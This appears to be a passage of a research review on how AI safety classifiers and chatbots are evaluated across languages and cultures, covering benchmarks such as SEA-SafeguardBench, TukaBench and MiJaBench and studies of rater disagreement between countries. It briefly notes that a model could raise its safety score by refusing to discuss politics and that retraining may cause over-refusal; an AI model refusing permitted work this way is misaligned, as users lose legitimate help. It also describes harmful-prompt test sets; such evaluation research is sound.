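The benchmark that best separates language from culture is *SEA-SafeguardBench*, by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in Singapore, Thailand and the Gulf or at Google. It tests safety classifiers on 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Every Southeast Asian item has an English version.

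The benchmark has a set of general questions translated from English benchmarks and two sets about local culture. For one, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about local subjects such as festivals, landmarks and public figures. For the other, the researchers listed things people should not do in each country and generated requests that encourage doing them.

The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. A high score means the classifier finds the harmful prompts without flagging many safe ones.

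| Prompts | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Southeast Asian languages | Llama Guard 4, English | Llama Guard 4, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, translated | 94.9 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| Local subjects, by native speakers | 98.9 | 98.1 | 94.6 | 84.7 |
| Local taboos | 65.2 | 59.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |

Across all the classifiers, changing the language from English lowered the score by five or six points in each set. Changing the subject from general harms to local taboos lowered it by about 36 points, even in English. The prompts written by native speakers were no harder than the translated ones. The classifiers could handle the name of a Thai festival when the request was plainly harmful or plainly safe, but did worse when the right answer depended on why something was offensive.

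The set that exposed the most failures was therefore one that researchers built from English templates and had professionally translated. Local people identified the taboos and judged what broke them. This supports Okolo's complaint about American content more than it supports a rule that every test must begin in a local language.

The 36-point drop probably exaggerates the difficulty. A classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful, which is about half in the general set. Annotators could not agree on many of the taboo prompts, and Tasawong and colleagues counted these as safe, which lowers a guesser's score. They also discarded requests that a language model refused, so the remaining ones were harder by design. When judging responses, the classifiers did 21 points worse on taboos than on general harms. This is stronger evidence of a real weakness,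 because Tasawong and colleagues counted disputed responses as harmful, which raises a guesser's score.

AI Singapore's adapted model scored 7.3 points higher on taboo prompts in Southeast Asian languages when instructed to consider the country's norms. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Apparently, a model can apply the norms only if it has already learned them.

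A local norm is also not always a sound safety rule. Some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others considered it unsafe, and the researchers marked such cases as sensitive. If a state institute counted them all as harmful, a model could earn a higher safety score by refusing to discuss politics.

The researchers paid their annotators $18 an hour and wanted to cover more countries, but they found no qualified annotators for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Timor-Leste. Benchmarks that depend on local people can therefore leave out the same small countries that translated benchmarks do.

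### Translated and localised prompts in Africa

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) compare translated and local prompts more closely. They took 100 harmful prompts from an English benchmark and had people correct machine translations of them into Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. They then adapted the same 100 prompts to African settings and had those versions translated too. For example, a prompt about cheating in exams became one about Uganda's national school exams.

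Models refused the adapted prompts less often than the translated ones. Because both sets come from the same originals, this is some of the best evidence that local content matters. But the adapted prompts also contain more names and details, so cultural setting may not fully explain the lower refusal rate. Researchers could test this by adding the same amount of American detail to the originals.

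TukaBench also has 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English without seeing the older benchmark, along with versions that mix English with an African language. Native speakers of the other languages replaced the places and institutions with their own. But Akinode and colleagues removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which they did not do for the translated set. A higher failure rate on the Nigerian prompts would therefore be weak evidence of who writes better tests.

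Fewer refusals also do not always mean more harm. The researchers recorded whether a model complied, refused or gave an answer that missed the point. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 56.3 per cent in English to 17.8 per cent in African languages, but its rate of harmful compliance barely changed, because 44.1 per cent of its answers in African languages missed the point. Harmful compliance fell from 23.1 to 9.0 per cent for Grok-4 and rose from 13.9 to 32.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

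A larger experiment found no general advantage for local content. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares translated prompts with versions in which a program inserted local organisations, events or places into the same template. Across eight open models and two sets of prompts, the localised versions produced harmful answers more often in only two of 16 comparisons, and in one of those the difference was a tenth of a point.

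The localised sets were smaller and did not cover every template, so the averages are not perfectly comparable. Language models, not local people, chose the references, although reviewers fluent in the languages rated their cultural fit at 4.46 out of 5. The result still weakens the claim in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) that tests with machine-translated prompts give a lower bound on the danger. That small study found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. Fully local prompts might raise or lower the count of 35.

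Localised prompts that cause fewer failures overall can still expose new ones. The paper on templates also reports that some localised prompts exposed failures that the translated versions had missed. If 20 of 100 translated prompts cause a failure and only 15 of 100 localised ones do, but ten of those 15 reveal weaknesses that no translated prompt found, a developer would have good reason to want both sets.

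### MiJaBench and the choice of question

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models protect some groups from hate speech better than others. Most benchmarks put all such attacks in one category, which hides any difference between groups. The team, at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, built MiJaBench, with 25,981 prompts in English about 13 groups and 17,980 in Portuguese about nine. It scored the responses of 14 models by target group.

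The rate at which a model resisted attacks varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on the group. The table shows how far each group's average was above or below the overall average.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
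| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Black people had the best protection in both languages and disabled people the worst. The gaps were smaller in Portuguese, and the ranking of groups changed a little. Brito and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed the priorities of American public debate, which would explain why the groups prominent in it are best protected. That is plausible, but they did not examine the models' training data.

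MiJaBench does not directly compare native and translated items. Its English and Portuguese halves start from separate collections of hate speech, cover partly different groups and have no matching prompts. A language model wrote the final prompts in both languages. The Portuguese half adds immigrants and older people as targets, two groups that a translation of the English half would have left out.

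The main finding also appears in English, so any American laboratory could have looked for it. In this case, evaluators from another region contributed by asking who a safeguard protects. Hiring translators would not have raised that question, though a disability group in Chicago might well have.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

No published study appears to have directly compared tests written by local and foreign authors. To do so, researchers could give a Kenyan team and a British team the same description of a harm, the same models and the same number of paid hours. The teams should have similar experience of testing AI and follow the same rule on whether to drop prompts that a model refuses. Translators would then produce English and Kiswahili versions of both sets of prompts, so that researchers could separate the effect of authorship from the effect of language. Raters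 would score all the models' answers without knowing which team had written the prompts.

A second British team would also be needed, because any additional set of tests is likely to find something new. Suppose the first British team finds 20 kinds of failure, the Kenyan team adds nine more and the second British team adds four. The Kenyan team's advantage is then five kinds of failure, not nine. If the second British team also added nine, the results would show a benefit from more testing but none from local knowledge.

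Each team would have to write a set of about 290 independent prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20 to 30 per cent. Writing them would take one person just over a week at ten minutes a prompt, so most of the work would be rating the answers.

### Whether the tests changed any models

No AI company appears to have announced a change to a model because of Singapore's challenges or any of these benchmarks. Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Meta were among the companies that cooperated with the 2024 challenge, and IMDA recommended that developers hire people with the right language skills and use more representative data. The companies may have acted on this privately. OpenAI fixed GPT-5 after the British tests, but those testers had access before its release, whereas the regional tests mostly covered models that were already public.

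Brito and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on examples from MiJaBench, leaving out all those about Native Americans. The retraining still raised the share of attacks on that group that the model resisted from 32 to 73 per cent. They did not test the retrained model on harmless prompts, so part of the improvement could come from refusing too much.

Others have built separate safety classifiers. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents one trained on culturally grounded data in eight languages used in Southeast Asia, and *AfriGuard* (2026) describes another for African languages. A ministry in Jakarta or Abuja could put such a classifier in front of a foreign company's chatbot without asking the company to change its model. The ministry would have to test the two together first, since a classifier that blocks insults about caste or region might also block a citizen's report of them.

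## Experiments in which people from different countries judge the same output

Rating experiments show the same material to people in several countries and compare their labels. They come closest to isolating the effect of who evaluates, because when a Kenyan team and a British team write separate tests, the questions differ as well as the people. But they isolate this effect only for scoring. The raters don't choose the questions, so their labels can't show which failures they would have found by testing a system themselves.

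### Two countries on two platforms

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which raters in India and the United States judged the last reply in each of 990 chatbot conversations. For each reply, raters answered 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation with "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The experiment collected 40 answers to every question, while evaluators commonly use three to five raters per item. The 96 raters came from two rating platforms, and the researchers repeated the experiment four months later with mostly new raters.

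For about a quarter of the conversations, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly equal, with 15 to 25 on each side. A panel of three would still have produced a majority, without showing how divided people were.

Aroyo and colleagues also measured how far apart two raters from the same group were. They recorded each answer as three entries, so a single different answer changes two of the 72 entries per conversation. If the published distances are the shares of entries that differ, they convert as follows:

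| Average number of the 24 answers on which two raters differed | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Platform 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Raters in India disagreed with each other more than raters in the United States did. But Americans on one platform disagreed about as much as Indians on the other, so the platform mattered roughly as much as the country. The platform with those American raters supplied only 12 people per country, so a few unusual raters could account for much of the gap.

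Some raters also changed their answers between rounds. Of the 19 who took part in both, 11 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. The average rater gave about 10,300 answers per round. The same panel can therefore reach a different verdict when it repeats the task.

### Twenty-one countries and six moral concerns

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight cultural regions. Together they scored 4,554 social media comments in English, not AI output. Each person scored 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4), and at least three people from every region scored each comment.

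Average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries) to 1.13 in Latin America and 1.19 in the Arab countries. Scores differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status. The differences were modest, however, as the largest gap, 0.39 points, is less than three-tenths of the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores in those regions.

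The raters also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns. Two of these concerns, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination), accounted for part of the regional differences. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points. The country's average on either concern had no significant effect on the ratings.

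*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) grouped the same people by region and then by moral values, and the regions generally had more distinct views than the moral groups. This is some evidence for recruiting raters by region rather than by moral values. People within either kind of group still agreed little. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between them. The researchers picked many of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so agreement on everyday chatbot answers would probably be higher.

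### When the make-up of a panel decides the verdict

Even a modest difference between countries can change the verdict on an answer. Suppose an evaluator recruits a large panel of raters from two countries, A and B, and fails any answer that more than half of the panel calls unsafe.

| Hypothetical answer | Unsafe to raters in A | Unsafe to raters in B | Panel four-fifths from A | Panel four-fifths from B |
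|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about a religious minority | 40% | 60% | 44%: passes | 56%: fails |
| Advice on stalking a former partner | 80% | 90% | 82%: fails | 88%: fails |
| A recipe that uses wine | 5% | 15% | 7%: passes | 13%: passes |

The first panel's figure for the joke is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 per cent. A mixed panel's figure lies between those of the two countries, so the mix of raters can change whether an output passes only if the pass mark also lies between them. Raters in B are also stricter about the stalking advice, but any mix of raters would fail it.

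In a small panel, chance affects the result as much as nationality does. A panel of four raters from A and one from B would fail the joke about 39 per cent of the time, and a panel of one from A and four from B about 61 per cent. With 100 raters, 80 of them from A, the figure would drop to about 9 per cent.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a label changes with the country of the people who assign it. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether 1,580 English posts were hate speech, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 per cent of the posts.

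That figure exaggerates the effect of nationality. Two panels drawn at random from all 25 raters disagreed on about 19 per cent of posts, and panels from two different countries disagreed on 21.2 per cent on average, so nationality added only about two percentage points. Panels from Singapore and South Africa disagreed more, on 26 per cent of posts, while those from Australia and Britain disagreed on only 16.3 per cent, less than the random panels.

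Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for items that only one culture considered unsafe. They reanalysed existing datasets, sorting raters into four groups by their countries' positions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. In most datasets, about 10 per cent of items were probably judged unsafe by a majority in exactly one group, or about 3 per cent under a stricter threshold. Evaluators who left that group out would have passed these items.

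The method could have flagged some of these items by chance, because it accepts groups with as few as three raters. If two groups of three came from the same population, in which 30 per cent of people consider an item unsafe, the main rule would still flag the item as culturally sensitive about 17 per cent of the time, and the stricter rule about 2 per cent. Most of the datasets had more raters and many clear-cut items, so these figures can't be subtracted from the results. But they are a good reason to treat 10 per cent as an upper estimate for this kind of material.

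### Individuals differ more than countries

Researchers often use a multilevel model to divide up the variation in ratings. The model treats each rating as the sum of the effects of the item, the rater's region and country, and the individual rater, plus a remainder. Researchers then compare the variance (the average squared deviation) of each part.

In the 21-country study, differences between individuals made up 39.5 per cent of the variance, differences between countries 2.9 per cent, and differences between regions 0.7 per cent. The rest came from the comments and from unexplained variation. Individual differences accounted for about eleven times as much variance as country and region together. Variance is calculated from squared differences, so the typical gap between individuals was about 3.3 times the typical gap between countries.

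In a reanalysis of eight datasets, Saakyan and colleagues similarly found that knowing a rater's cultural zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5 per cent on average, roughly as much as knowing their age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. The average falls to about 3 per cent without one dataset, in which the reduction was 18 per cent. Raters in that dataset judged different images in each culture, so part of the effect may come from the images. Culture still improved predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics.

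Other studies give less support to explaining ratings by group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added raters' demographics to models that predict how individuals label toxic text, but this did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models usually predicted a person's ratings better from examples of their earlier ratings than from their demographics. *PluriHarms* (2026), which used only American raters, also got better predictions by modelling individuals than by assuming consensus.

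The choice of statistical method can decide whether a group effect appears. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reported that Black raters and people over 60 found the same comments more offensive than other raters did. *Who and What?* (2026) included features of the text in its analysis of the same dataset and a second one, and found that no rater characteristic remained significant on its own. Some combinations of characteristics still mattered. For example, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. Both studies tested demographic traits other than nationality, but they give reason not to treat any single trait as the cause of a difference in ratings.

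People from the same country often disagree about their own culture too. In *XL-SafetyBench*, two native speakers from the same country rated each item's cultural sensitivity. Their agreement averaged 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers usually call moderate, so one Kenyan's ratings can't be assumed to represent the views of Kenyans in general.

Yet raters' nationality can determine a panel's verdict even when it explains very little of the variance in their labels. With equal numbers of raters from A and B, nationality explains 4 per cent of the variance in labels for the joke. Someone who guessed a rater's label from nationality alone would be right 60 per cent of the time. A panel drawn from A would still tend to pass the joke, and one from B to fail it.

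Whether differences between individuals or between countries cause more error depends on the number of raters. Individual differences average out as an evaluator adds raters, but if all the raters come from one country, adding more doesn't remove that country's leaning. With the variances in the 21-country study, the country and region effect would become the larger source of error somewhere between 11 and 27 raters, depending on how much of the unexplained variation is noise. Having too few raters is therefore usually the bigger problem for a panel of five, but not for a panel of 50 drawn from a single country, where the lack of raters from elsewhere matters more.

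These calculations can also miss disagreements about particular kinds of content, because the model's country effect measures only whether a country's raters are harsher in general. If Nigerians are stricter than Germans about insults to religion but more lenient about swearing, the two differences can cancel out.

### AI images and severity scales

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI-generated images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They recruited 630 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and collected an average of 32 ratings for each of about 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age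 group compared with the oldest.

Training made a more visible difference. For about a quarter of the images, most raters trained in a safety policy chose "safe", but the diverse panel considered the image unsafe. Many of these disagreements concerned bias. The trained raters were often stricter about violent images. A company that uses only its own trained staff could therefore miss problems that ordinary users notice, whatever country the staff come from.

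Averages can also mislead when people use a scale differently. One rater may choose only 0 or 4 while another stays between 1 and 3, even though both rank the images in the same order. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) separated scale use from sensitivity to harm. They checked whether a group's higher scores went to more serious violations, and whether the group distinguished serious violations from minor ones.

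The answer depended on who defined "serious". When trained raters set the standard, the order of scores from East Asian and Latin American ethnic groups matched the order of severity least closely. When the other untrained raters set it, the scores from Black groups matched least closely. An evaluator who used such a check to remove "unreliable" raters could remove the people whose views differ most from the majority's. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

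The wording of a question also affects how much groups differ. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful an image was to them personally, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. When the question was how harmful it would be to other people, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap shrank by more than half. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments that 637 raters wrote about such images. Raters often called distorted faces scary, or worried that red paint looked like blood. Scores for "harm" may therefore partly reflect flaws in how the model draws.

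### What can pass for culture

The effects of platform and country are hard to separate because few platforms recruit everywhere. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African raters on Prolific, their Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their Singaporeans on Tictag. The Singaporeans' labels differed most from the others', but they were also the only raters recruited on Tictag. The platform can't explain everything, since British and American raters agreed more than random panels did despite being recruited on different platforms.

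Saakyan and colleagues warn that people with more than one nationality may report whichever earns the highest wage, which would make the nationality records less accurate. In the image data, cultural zone predicted safety ratings when the researchers based it on country of birth, but not when they based it on nationality. Pay may also affect who signs up, since the same sum may be generous in Accra but low in Amsterdam.

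Language affects both who takes part and what they understand. The 21-country study accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6 per cent of the comments, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People in mostly English-speaking countries probably did not understand less. They may have been more willing to say when they did not understand, while others guessed.

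Using the raters' own languages helps comprehension but creates a different problem, because the wording then varies along with the country. For *Multi3Hate* (2024), 445 raters judged 300 memes, each available in five languages.

The effects of raters' ages and instructions can also be mistaken for effects of nationality. Chinese raters gave the lowest scores in the 21-country study, but more than two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country. The regional differences remained when the researchers excluded China. Giving raters a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

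A better experiment would recruit from at least two platforms in each country, give everyone the same practice items, and ask some people to rate the same answers again later. Researchers could then compare the gap between countries with the gaps between platforms and between the same person's first and second ratings.

### Regions with few raters

Saakyan and colleagues searched for safety datasets and found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. None of the eight had people living in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America and people elsewhere all judge the same AI output. The datasets that cover those regions either used social media posts and descriptions of harmful content, or gave each rater or culture different AI output to judge.

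Sub-Saharan Africa is especially thinly covered. Its raters in the 21-country study came only from Ghana and Nigeria, with none from Kenya, Ethiopia or any French-speaking country. The study did not treat Southeast Asia as a separate region, and its raters there came only from Singapore and Vietnam. Latin American raters came from three countries, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. The English requirement also excluded people who read only Hausa or Javanese, whom safeguards designed in English may protect least.

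*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey, covered Southeast Asia better. Its 1,696 respondents were internet users from eight countries, including Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, but none were from sub-Saharan Africa. In every country, perceived severity rose steeply as the content became worse, but respondents in different countries disagreed about which kinds of content were worst. People in different countries may therefore agree more easily on a severity scale than on a ranking of harms.

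Saakyan and colleagues left out raters born in Malawi, Honduras and several other countries, probably because the World Values Survey data did not place those countries in a cultural zone. The cultural map they used also puts the Philippines in the same zone as Guatemala. Groups this broad are useful for statistics but a poor guide for a Philippine ministry deciding whom to hire.

### What to do when raters disagree

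The simplest way to combine the judgments is a majority vote. It gives a clear result but hides a near-even split, and the largest group on the panel usually wins. Recruiting equal numbers from every country would stop one country from dominating, but it would also give Singapore as much weight as Indonesia, so the result would not represent users across Southeast Asia.

A developer could instead apply a separate threshold in each country, letting the joke through in A and blocking it in B. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) could provide a basis for this. Its dataset of 6,448 prompts covers Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Three local raters judge each sampled answer by local standards, rating safety separately from cultural appropriateness. For example, advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore is unsafe because e-cigarettes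 are illegal there. Advice to give someone a clock is physically safe but may be culturally inappropriate, because in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

That separation is useful because the two kinds of question need different evidence. A lawyer can settle whether e-cigarettes are legal, and raters' votes should not overrule the answer. Whether a gift is offensive depends on what people think, and three raters are too few to measure that reliably. Raters in different countries also judge different prompts, so the dataset can't show how much countries differ in judging the same output.

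Separate thresholds can also harm minorities. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with insults aimed at gay people, a national threshold would let a chatbot repeat them. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fair treatment of marginalised groups within it. In their study, a comment about transgender athletes and students offended a majority of raters in four regions but not in the other four. Some regions may have had as few as three raters, so one person could have changed some of those majorities.

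*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) proposes giving more attention to the people an insult targets. Its model predicts how members of the targeted group would rate a piece of text. If the predicted rating differs from the majority's, the model flags the text for human reviewers, who decide what to do. This prevents a large majority from overriding the targeted group's view without anyone noticing.

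The most informative option is to report the spread between countries, such as "40 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B", as well as a verdict. Estimating each country's share to within ten percentage points takes about 95 raters per country, so ten countries would need about 950 ratings for a single answer. At two minutes each, that is almost 32 hours of work.

Evaluators could reduce the cost by starting with a few raters in each country and adding more only where the vote is close. Saakyan and colleagues found that trained language models could help identify contested items but could not reliably replace raters from different cultures. If evaluators also published each rater's label and country, without names, a health ministry in Jakarta could recalculate the result with more weight on Indonesian raters.
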